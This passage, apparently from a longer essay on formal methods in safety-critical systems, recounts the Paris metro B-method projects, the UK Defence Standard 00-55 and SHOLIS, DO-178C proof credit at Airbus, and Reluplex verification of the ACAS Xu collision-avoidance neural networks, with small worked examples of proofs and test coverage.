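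The regulator audited samples of the finished work instead of reviewing all of it. Wassyng and Lawford, who both took part in the project, consider it a success. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) looks back on thirteen years of work on these systems, which shows how long the method took to become routine.

### SACEM, a late proof in Paris

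RATP had also dealt with late proof on RER line A, a crowded regional line through Paris. It wanted to run trains every 2 minutes instead of every 2½, which would let the line carry 25% more passengers and avoid having to build another. A new system called SACEM would calculate each train's safe speed from its distance to the train ahead and apply the brakes if the driver exceeded it. No French railway had relied on software for such a task before.

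Pierre Chapront, a manager at the lead contractor, GEC Alsthom, thought that testing such a new system exhaustively would be impossible. The contractors therefore used a method devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each procedure in a program, someone writes down what must be true before it runs and what should be true afterward, then proves that the second condition will hold if the first does. The method exposed bugs, some of them dangerous, but it was very cumbersome, and the contractors ended up with several sets of proved procedures without knowing whether they were consistent.

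RATP wanted to "validate the validation", so a team used Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method to specify the system again, from the top level down to the earlier proofs. Pelhate (2001), RATP's head of safety software, reported in *B* that the new specification and proof had revealed about 20 design and coding errors and delayed the opening by a year. SACEM went into service in August 1988 and reached the 2-minute interval the following May.

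The formal work took 120,000 hours for 9,000 lines of code, or about 13 hours a line, and the contractors saved nothing on testing. The contractors still told Craigen and colleagues that proof had not raised the total cost. They had no figures to support this, but even an expensive proof cost little compared with a new railway line.

### How B refines a specification into code

In the B method, a designer starts with an abstract specification and replaces it in steps with versions closer to a program. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, which are the statements that must be true for the new version to meet the requirements of the old one. An automatic prover proves most of them, and a person guides the tool through the rest.

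Suppose the track ahead of a train has 100 blocks, numbered from the nearest. The specification keeps a set, `occupied`, of the numbers of all blocks that contain another train. One operation returns `limit`, the last block the train may enter. It can return any number from 0 to 100, as long as none of the blocks from 1 to `limit` is in `occupied`.

The first refinement replaces the set with an array, `occ`, of 100 true-or-false values. The designer states that block *i* is in `occupied` exactly when `occ[i]` is true, and every operation must preserve this link. For instance, when another train enters block 7, the specification adds 7 to the set, so the refinement must make `occ[7]` true and leave the other values unchanged.

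The next refinement supplies the code that finds `limit`. Here `and then` means the program evaluates the second condition only if the first is true.

```
limit := 0
while limit < 100 and then not occ[limit + 1] do
    limit := limit + 1
end
```

The designer also supplies an invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every pass through the loop. In this case, `limit` lies between 0 and 100, and blocks 1 to `limit` are free. The main proof obligations are:

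1. The invariant holds at the start. It does, because `limit` is 0 and there are no blocks to check.
2. Each pass preserves it. The program adds 1 only when `limit` is below 100 and the next block is free.
3. The program never reads outside the array. It reads `occ[limit + 1]` only when `limit` is below 100, so the index is between 1 and 100.
4. The loop ends. The number 100 − `limit` falls by 1 on each pass and cannot go below 0.
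5. The result is one that the specification allows. The invariant makes the first `limit` values in `occ` false, and the link between `occ` and `occupied` turns this into the original promise.

If the programmer writes `limit <= 100` by mistake, the third obligation cannot be proved, because the program could try to read `occ[101]`, which does not exist. The programmer finds the error without having to think of a test with 100 free blocks.

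Like the drug pump's specification, this one permits a program that always returns 0. A better specification would require the largest safe number. The loop meets that requirement too, because it stops only at block 100 or just before an occupied block. After the last refinement, another tool translates the result into an ordinary programming language.

### Line 14 and the lines that followed

RATP's experience with SACEM led it to use formal methods for line 14, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains running as little as 85 seconds apart. According to Pelhate, the safety-critical part of the software consisted of 115,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in critical systems. The developers proved all 27,800 proof obligations generated for the software.

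Pelhate describes a process in which proof replaces unit tests, which exercise each small piece of a program separately. Developers still test how the pieces work together and whether the finished system does what its users need, and someone also checks the proof work. RATP demanded proof but accepted it in place of some tests, a concession SACEM's contractors had not received. Pelhate said the process cost about the same as ordinary software development and produced higher-quality software. He was RATP's manager for this software, so he was well placed to know but hardly neutral.

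In 1999 Patrick Behm and colleagues reported that they had found no bugs in the proved software after finishing the proofs. The result is impressive for a program of that size, but the line had been running for only about a year, and they were reporting on a system they had built themselves. The result also covers only the proved part of the software. B was suited to code that runs in sequence without interruption, so Pelhate excluded real-time behavior and the underlying system software from its scope.

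Matra Transport, which built line 14's system and later became part of Siemens, kept using the method. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), a set of slides about the automatic shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, describes the same process, again without unit tests. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, gives figures for both projects.

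| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months spent on those | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The shuttle needed less human work on proofs despite having almost twice as much code. On line 14, people guided about 2,250 proofs, or roughly 15 per working day, so most must have been fairly easy.

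The proofs were also a small part of the job. Siemens later used B for New York's Canarsie line, which *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) describes. According to the figures on the mailing list, formalizing the requirements for that software took 28 person-months, refining them into code took 9, and guiding the proofs took another 9. Later projects could also save some of the formalizing and refining. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), the main metro suppliers reuse existing B models as much as they can for new lines.

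### What explains the difference

SACEM is a better comparison for line 14 than Darlington because the buyer was the same, Matra worked on both systems, and both used B. Proof came late on SACEM and delayed it by a year. On line 14, the developers could correct a failed proof while the design was still on paper. Darlington's redesign also supports doing proof early, so timing explains a good deal of the difference. But in both Paris and Ontario, the second attempt also had better tools and people who had learned from the first, so neither pair shows the effect of timing alone.

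The software's narrow function helps explain why all of these projects could be finished, but does little to explain why some went better than others. The Darlington software determines only whether to stop the reactor, while separate computers control it in normal use. SACEM's protection software mainly determines whether a train is going too fast. Both can rely on a simple action, stopping, that is nearly always safe. Line 14's software had to do more because the trains have no driver, yet that project went more smoothly.

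Money mattered mainly because of when it was spent. RATP and its partners paid for the method before they needed it on line 14. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) attributes B's early spread on railways to the difficult experience with SACEM and to large investments by RATP, the national railway and a public transport research institute. Ontario Hydro also ended up spending heavily, but on overtime and interest. Its analysts had to invent much of their method during the work.

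RATP also had a clearer idea than the buyer at Darlington of what it had to deliver. It commissioned its trains and was responsible for certifying their safety, so it could decide early what evidence it would accept. Darlington, as Kelly noted, had no agreed, measurable definition of acceptable engineering for such software. The verification process kept changing, and its completion was always "two weeks away". The unsettled rules may have delayed the project as much as the mathematics did.

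Neither case offers a fair comparison with a system built without formal proof. Nobody built a matching control system for line 14 by ordinary methods, and Pelhate's claim about cost is a general judgment, not a measurement. Reactors so rarely need an emergency shutdown that even decades of operation would reveal little about whether Darlington's software was safer than the hard-wired system it was modeled on, at Ontario Hydro's Bruce station.

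The suppliers' later choices are more informative. By 2001 Matra was using B on all its projects, even for parts that did not affect safety, which suggests its managers thought the method paid for itself. GEC Alsthom also made formal methods part of its software strategy after SACEM, and saw them as a selling point for exports. But on its next speed control system for the French national railway, the company left out part of the proof to meet its deadlines.

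## The British defence standard that required formal methods

RATP ordered proofs for particular systems, but in 1991 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-55, which required formal methods for all the safety-critical software it bought. Formal methods include writing specifications in mathematical notation and proving that designs and code satisfy them. Suppliers disliked the standard, few used its formal route, and the ministry declared it obsolete in 2005. But one project that followed it kept unusually detailed records of what its proofs cost and what they found.

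### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

The ministry had already run into trouble with a claim of proof. In the 1980s one of its laboratories, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as aircraft control. According to *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991), it was the first microprocessor sold with a claim that its design was proven correct.

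A proof about a chip, like one in the B method, has to connect a series of increasingly detailed descriptions, from what each instruction should do down to the chip's logic gates. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a theorem prover on the upper levels of VIPER and openly stated what remained unproved. VIPER's developers conceded in *The Formal Specification and Partial Verification of VIPER* that the proof had gaps concerning the meaning of computer arithmetic, but informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips made them confident in the design. They also accepted that nobody can strictly prove a physical device correct, because devices wear out and break.

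Charter Technologies, a small company that sold development tools for VIPER, sued the ministry over the claim of proof. The ministry contested the suit, and Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no judge ruled on what "proof" meant. MacKenzie thought the controversy showed a fundamental disagreement about the word. Some people call a careful written argument a proof, while others reserve the term for a chain of steps that a machine can check. A buyer who demands proof has to say which kind is enough and how much of the product it must cover.

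### What the standard demanded

Work on 00-55 began inside the ministry in the early 1980s, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. The ministry preferred to use existing international standards, but a minister told Parliament in April 1989 that no adequate one existed for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, 1989). Earlier that month, he had said that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory.

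The draft came out in May. Jones and Thomas (2020) report in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* that firms tried to have it withdrawn. Their main complaint was that the technology of the time could not support so much formality. Cost was another common objection to formal methods. Barroca and McDermid observed in *Formal Methods* that each side in the wider debate held an extreme view, at least according to its opponents. One side was said to believe that formal methods would solve everything, and the other that they were almost useless.

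The Ministry of Defence kept the requirement in its interim standard of April 1991, *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment*. Suppliers had to write a formal specification and a formal design, then give formal arguments that the design met the specification and that the code met the design. The standard applied to all software that the ministry designated safety critical, but did not deal with the safety of the whole system. A companion standard, 00-56, covered the hazard analysis that identified such software and ranked it on four levels.

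The Sizewell B nuclear station, which was outside the ministry's control, showed why a supplier with existing software might object. The American company Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code for the reactor's protection system without a formal specification. The nuclear regulator then decided that the software needed formal verification, so British analysts had to translate the specification documents into mathematics by hand and build a translator for the code. The work lasted from 1989 to 1993. Jones and Thomas put its cost at £7 million and the team's peak size at more than 80 people. A review by the station's owner attributed the high cost largely to the manual translation. Standard 00-55 avoided this problem on new projects by requiring the formal specification first, but it could not do so for existing software.

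### SHOLIS, a system built to the standard

A helicopter can land safely on a moving ship only within certain limits, which depend on the helicopter and the operation. The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) stores these limits, compares them with sensor readings and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. An error in the system could contribute to the loss of an aircraft. Praxis Critical Systems, a British software company, began work on the application software in 1993. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, King, Hammond and colleagues (2000) wrote that they believed SHOLIS was the first project completed against the 1991 version of the standard. The ministry had replaced that version by the time they first published their results in 1999.

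Praxis started with more than 4,000 statements of requirements in English. It then wrote a specification of about 300 pages, partly in English and partly in Z, a notation based on set theory. The finished program had 13,000 lines of declarations and 14,000 lines of statements, plus 74,000 lines of annotations for the analysis tools. The whole job took 19 person-years.

Engineers carried out about 150 proofs on the Z documents, and these proofs filled 500 pages. Most were "precondition proofs", which check that an operation is possible whenever its designer expects it to be. Suppose, for example, that an alarm's volume *v* must stay between 0 and 10 and that, under the specification, pressing a button changes it to *v* + 1. The engineer tries to show that for every permitted *v* there is a permitted new volume. This works from 0 to 9 but fails at 10, because 11 is not allowed. The specification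 is missing a case, which the engineer can add before anyone writes any code.

In the real specification, precondition proofs exposed 11 operations that contradicted themselves or the system's other rules, and 7 with missing cases. Engineers also found 6 operations that were mathematically consistent but did the wrong thing. No proof failed for these 6, but the engineers noticed the errors because they had to understand each operation closely enough to prove something about it.

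They also proved that the system would sound an alarm when certain readings were outside their limits and stay silent when the readings were within them. Proving the silence matters because a false alarm could prevent a helicopter from landing safely. It also rules out a program that always sounds the alarm.

Praxis wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, and specified the critical procedures by Hoare's method, which SACEM's contractors had also used. The SPARK tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations and proved about three-quarters of them automatically. About 5,900 of the obligations concerned errors such as overflow or division by zero, which Praxis ruled out across the SPARK code. Praxis attempted proofs of correct function only for the most critical parts.

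### Faults found by proof and by testing

The figures below for each phase come from the team's earlier paper, *The Value of Verification* (1999), which counted as a fault any error in the development, even a clerical one, that required a change. The last column divides each phase's share of the faults by its share of the effort. It covers only phases whose main purpose was to find faults.

| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults ÷ effort |
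|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.5% | 5% | |
| Proof of the Z documents | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.5% | 17.5% | |
| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
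| Other, mainly management | 8% | 32% | |

Proving the Z documents found the same share of the faults as unit testing, but took about six person-months rather than nearly five person-years. Per unit of effort, the Z proofs found ten times as many faults as unit testing, and the code proofs found about twice as many.

The order of the phases helps explain the first result. The Z proofs were done before any testing, so they could find the easy faults first. But two teams had already formally reviewed the specification. During the proof work, another team used the same specification to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the proofs exposed 50 faults in the specification and the test writing exposed 4. This is probably the study's best evidence for proof, although the test writers' main job was to produce tests.

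Much of the unit testing was done before code proof, which left fewer faults for proof to find. When King and colleagues sampled some of the faults that unit testing had found, they confirmed that code proof would have caught them too, but they had not analyzed how serious the faults were. Most of the faults found by code proof would have caused trouble only in very unlikely circumstances, whereas unit and integration tests found several that could have appeared in normal use. Two of these were in critical calculations, where the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. Code proof did find one significant bug that the earlier tests had missed. Once the developer understood it, they could put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

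The proofs also left out parts of the system. The device drivers had no formal specification, and a full statement of what the top-level scheduler should do would have run to thousands of lines. The compiler's optimizer had a bug, so the team switched the optimizer off. King and colleagues doubted that they could have proved as much about a system spread over many computers.

The study covers only 330 faults from one project, so it cannot settle how proof compares with testing in general. Three of its four main contributors worked for Praxis, which also owned the SPARK tools. A less experienced firm would have faced higher costs, because all the proof engineers had years of experience with formal methods and Praxis would have written the Z specification even without planning any proofs. The figures cover faults found during development, so they do not show how SHOLIS performed at sea. Still,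 they are strong evidence against the suppliers' claim that the standard required the impossible.

The ministry seems to have had little interest in the proofs. An independent team within Praxis reviewed some of the Z proofs and the code proofs, but the customer reviewed none.

### The C-130J and its anomaly rates

The ministry also bought products designed to other rules. One was the C-130J, a transport aircraft from the American company Lockheed. The ministry chose it while the software was still in development and asked for extensive static analysis, which examines code without running it. Around that time, Lockheed adopted SPARK for the mission computer, with help from Praxis. The ministry's demand for evidence therefore changed how at least part of the aircraft's software was written, although it did not require a proof of all the software.

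*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) gives anomaly rates from the analysis of various military aircraft programs. German led a group at the defense company QinetiQ that gave the ministry independent advice on certification.

| Language | Worst | Average | Best, with generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | |
| PLM | | 20 | |
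| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | | 12.5 | |
| SPARK | | 4 | |

The figures are anomalies per thousand lines of code, and only about 1% of the anomalies affected safety. German also compared software at Level A of the civil aviation software standard, the most critical level, with software at Level B, the next most critical. Level A requires more thorough testing, but German found no significant difference in anomaly rates and concluded that even extensive testing leaves faults that static analysis can find.

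Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams that analyzed the C-130J's software in about 1996, disputes this. In the mailing list post *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) says that most of the code had not yet gone through the verification that the civil standard requires. The anomalies also ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Peter Amey of Praxis had written that all the software already had its clearance, but Daniels's account is more credible because he took part in the analysis and gives specific reasons. If he is right, similar anomaly rates at Levels A and B are unsurprising, because most of Level A's extra testing had not happened yet. The comparison is then almost no evidence of whether finished software with a stricter label has fewer faults.

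The language figures are somewhat better evidence, but they also have problems. Daniels says there was only one SPARK program. The worst C program came from a supplier that had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The certification authority's representative rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement. *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, another post about the same analysis, adds that the best C program had a lower defect rate than the average Ada program. Ellims (2019), replying to Daniels, asked whether SPARK was a better language or just had better programmers. Amey's claim that C had 100 times as many errors as SPARK doesn't fit German's averages, which differ by a factor of 6 to 42.

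### How the ministry dropped the requirement

The ministry issued a full version of the standard in August 1997. According to German, a supplier could either use formal methods to make the software correct by design or use static analysis to check that the code conformed to the design. Either way, the supplier also had to test the software.

The formal approach was not widely adopted. German explains that some aircraft then entering service dated from the late 1970s, when the standard did not exist and tools for formal methods were very limited. More recent projects had short schedules and relied heavily on commercial components, whose makers had no reason to use formal methods because civil aviation authorities did not require them. The ministry could have insisted on formal methods, but it would have had to wait for new components or pay for late verification. Like the American agencies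 that asked for class A1, it often bought something less thoroughly verified.

Its general approach to safety was changing too. From 1992 it used safety arguments for aircraft, like those set out in a safety case. German thought these had two advantages over detailed rules: they left designers free to choose their methods and could cope with fast-changing technology. Civil standards for safety-related software had also developed since 1989, which weakened the original reason for having a separate military one.

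In December 2004 the Ministry of Defence published a new interim version of 00-56, built around the safety case, and in April 2005 it declared 00-55 obsolete. Suppliers could still offer proof as evidence, but they no longer had to. The ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) made the new 00-56 permanent.

Dropping the old rule left a gap in the guidance on developing and buying safety-related software. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) explains that the ministry had expected 00-56 to fill it, but several attempts to do so had failed, and the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defense standards. The ministry wanted clarity and consistency in its purchases, so it reissued 00-55 in December 2014 for "programmable elements", a term that includes some hardware as well as software. Jones and Thomas note that this version turned to civil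 standards.

### Inefficient proof or an inefficient rule

On SHOLIS, the proofs took 6.5% of the effort and found more than a fifth of the faults, so it is hard to blame the rule's failure on proof being inefficient wherever people used it. Limited use afterward doesn't show that a method was poor value either. IBM used Z on CICS, a large transaction processing product, and a comparison showed that it led to fewer late problems. Jones and Thomas still found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory by 2011, which they blame on changes in staff and management.

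But proof would have been very inefficient for much of what the ministry bought. German estimated that a military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, and that an analyst can formally verify about five lines a day. Verifying all of it would take 100,000 working days, or roughly 450 person-years. Retrospective static analysis cost less than $13 million per aircraft on average, under 0.4% of the development cost. Independent engineers found about 60% of the anomalies by reading through the code. German recommended using the more expensive techniques only where the safety argument required them.

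Praxis was similarly selective, reserving full proofs for the most critical parts of SHOLIS and using largely automatic checks for the rest. The main mistake in 00-55 was therefore its breadth. It demanded the same formal development from a small new system as from a large existing product, though the work required was modest for the first and enormous for the second.

The rule also gave firms too little in return for their proofs. RATP let proof replace unit tests on line 14, but the SHOLIS project carried out proofs and still spent a quarter of its effort on unit tests. Replacing even half of those tests would have saved more than two person-years, almost twice the effort that all the proofs took. Tests of calculations that involved rounding would still have been needed.

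## Aircraft software: proof in place of tests, and a neural network for collision avoidance

Civil aviation regulators are more flexible about proof than the Ministry of Defence was. They don't require it, but they let a company offer it in place of some tests, as Airbus has done on the A380 airliner. This approach has been harder to apply to neural networks, because the usual tests reveal little about them and proof tools work on only some of them.

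### What DO-178C requires

The main standard for airliner software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. A safety assessment sets the software's level according to how much harm its failure could do, and each level has its own list of objectives. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that these objectives cover requirements, design, coding and verification, and that developers may choose their own coding rules.

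| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Levels A and B differ by more than their total number of objectives, because someone other than the author must check the work for 30 objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B.

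The last column describes structural coverage. Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may be unnecessary.

Suppose software may open an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are spinning or the pilot has pulled an override. Level B requires one test in which the whole decision is true and one in which it is false. Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

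| Test | On the ground | Wheels spinning | Override | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the override. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is therefore enough. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations and needs at least 11 tests.

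Tests can achieve full coverage while trying few of the values used in those conditions. The drug pump program has one decision with one condition, so requests for 3 units and 20 units would cover it fully, even at level A, without revealing the overflow.

Verification accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software. Certification is responsible for only part of that cost, because a careful firm would test such software anyway. Suppose a project costs $100 million, half of it for verification. If the firm would have spent $40 million on verification without the standard, certification adds $10 million to a $90 million project, or 11%. If it would have spent only $10 million, certification adds 67%. Any estimate of the added cost therefore depends on a guess about what the firm would otherwise have spent. The verification figure also leaves out the extra work of writing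 requirements to the standard and the savings from catching faults before they reach an aircraft.

### Unit proof at Airbus

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) reports that Airbus has been adding formal verification to its development process since 2001. For one critical A380 application, engineers proved units of code correct instead of testing them. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris) says that only the design phase and how units were checked had to change.

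Airbus used a tool called Caveat, which handles programs written in a subset of the C language. It builds on Hoare's method, but works backward from what a function should guarantee to find what must be true at the start. For instance, if the code adds 1 to `n` and should leave `n` at 10 or lower, `n` must start at 9 or lower. The tool then tries to prove that every permitted input meets this condition. Airbus verified about 30,000 lines of embedded software this way instead of by unit testing. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that Airbus used Caveat on significant portions of the A380's flight control and guidance unit.

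Caveat had qualified as a verification tool under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Engineers could therefore rely on its results instead of repeating its work by hand, as engineers at Darlington had to.

Industry and regulators later wrote the practice into the standard. According to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a committee started revising DO-178B in 2005 and planned to finish in 2008. It finished in 2011, with a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who described the drafting, wanted to make formal methods a recognized approach to certification. Delseny worked for Airbus, which had already tried the method, so the rule drew on that company's experience.

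DO-333, an example of proof credit, requires a developer to show that the method of analysis is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and to justify the assumptions behind each proof. Without unit tests, there is no test coverage to measure, so the developer also needs other ways to find what coverage would have revealed. DO-333 adds four objectives for this purpose: to check whether the proofs cover every requirement in full, whether the set of requirements is complete, whether data flows anywhere it should not, and whether the program contains unneeded code. Military Embedded Systems says a combination of proof and reviews can meet these objectives.

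Caveat's proofs do not cover the compiler, so developers still test the compiled program. Military Embedded Systems describes one such check for SPARK. Engineers run the integration tests twice, once with the program's formal promises compiled in as runtime checks and once without them. If the outputs match, they can be confident that compiling the promises did not change the rest of the program.

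Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that replacing tests with proof was cost-effective at Airbus and the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. The savings came from maintenance, when engineers have to repeat checks after each change. At Darlington, the fear of repeating the verification had prevented changes altogether. Moy and his colleagues came from the two manufacturers, a research laboratory and software tool companies, so most of them had some stake in the result. But the manufacturers chose to use proof voluntarily, which suggests that they found it worthwhile.

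### From a table to 45 neural networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. ACAS X is a newer system designed to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts. Its version for drones, ACAS Xu, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. The table has seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, the table has a score for every advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

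The table takes up more than two gigabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports concern about whether certified avionics hardware could provide that much memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. A neural network consists of layers of nodes, and each node calculates a weighted sum of values from the layer before. In these networks, each hidden node then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the scores in the table.

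The researchers picked nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and trained a separate network for each combination of one of these values and one of the five possible previous advisories, 45 in all. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU nodes in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Together the networks need less than three megabytes, under 1/600 of the memory the table needs.

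Testers had previously run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points. Measuring structural coverage does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's nodes to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

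### Why each ReLU splits the problem

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and his colleagues built, looks for a counterexample to the desired property. It adds the opposite of that property to the equations that describe the network, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. If no such input exists, the property holds. When all the equations and limits are linear, a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can do this search efficiently. But ReLU is not linear, because it follows one formula for positive inputs and another for negative ones.

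For example, a tiny network might take an input *x* between −1 and 1 and have two ReLU nodes, *a* = max(0, *x* + 0.5) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 0.5). Its output is *y* = *a* − *b*, and we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. A node is "on" if it passes its sum through and "off" if it returns zero.

| *a* | *b* | Possible values of *x* | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
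| On | Off | −0.5 to 0.5 | *x* + 0.5, so at most 1 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | None | |

Each case is linear, so it is easy to check, and the property holds in all of them. But every extra node can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 nodes can have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

A tool can often avoid most of them. In the example, it needs only two cases if it splits on *b* alone. If *b* is on, *x* is at least 0.5, so *a* must be on too, and *y* is 1. If *b* is off, *x* is at most 0.5 and *y* equals *a*, which cannot exceed 1 whether it is on or off.

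Reluplex lets some nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the state of all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly.

### What Reluplex proved

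Katz and his colleagues checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one. The table below counts each check of one property on one network separately, and the hours cover only the checks that finished.

| Property | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
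| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (two versions) | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| "Strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
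| Three other checks for consistent advice | 3 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The property was stricter than necessary, but someone had to decide that after the proof failed, as Ontario Hydro's safety division did at Darlington. The decision may have been right, but a requirement that people can relax after a failure gives less assurance than one fixed in advance.

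The other violation was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining. Simulations had already shown the same problem. The strongest argument for Reluplex is therefore its 130 successful proofs of results that no number of simulations could have established.

Reluplex could also prove that small changes to an input would not alter the network's advice. On one network, it proved this for three of five arbitrarily chosen inputs, across the largest range of changes tested. Proving similar stability for all inputs at once worked only on small networks.

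### Rounding errors in the proofs

Computers usually do calculations like these in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. In common 64-bit floating point, 0.1 plus 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3. So a proof that the sum does not exceed 0.3, though correct for real numbers, does not hold for the computer's calculation.

Reluplex itself used floating-point arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and his colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee that the results were sound. This would make it hard for Reluplex to meet DO-333's condition that the method must never report a false property as true.

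Even a tool that made no rounding errors would face a similar problem, because the aircraft's computer also rounds when it runs the network, and different hardware or software may round differently. This also affects the annual contest for such tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In earlier years, the organizers allowed small errors when they checked a counterexample, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could be right under the rules.

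For 2026, the organizers specified which software runs each network. A counterexample now counts against a rival's proof only if it violates the property in that software, with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

Engineers can avoid many borderline cases by proving a stricter bound than they need. If a score must stay below 100, they can prove that it stays below 99.9, provided they can show that rounding never adds as much as 0.1. This resembles the safety margin that Littlewood and Strigini thought software lacked, and it's possible here because the outputs are continuous.

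The organizers can also catch false alarms more easily than false proofs. They can run a counterexample to see whether it works, but they usually don't know in advance whether a property is true. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, they find out only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

This matters more as AI systems write the verification tools. An AI coding assistant wrote most of vibecheck, the second-placed tool in 2026, over two months. Anyone who relies on its results has to trust that code, unless the tool also produces proofs that a simpler program can check. Katz and colleagues suggested checkable proofs as a next step in 2017.

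### From one advisory to a whole flight

None of the Reluplex proofs shows that ACAS Xu prevents collisions. Each proof covers one advisory at one moment, but whether the aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories, how the drone responds to them, and what the other aircraft does.

To verify this whole control loop, a tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds. It finds every advisory the network might give, calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats. With five possible advisories, ten steps allow up to 9.8 million sequences. The tool cannot follow infinitely many positions one by one, so it encloses them in simple shapes that are slightly too large. The excess adds up over the steps, so the shapes may eventually include a collision that could not happen in a real flight.

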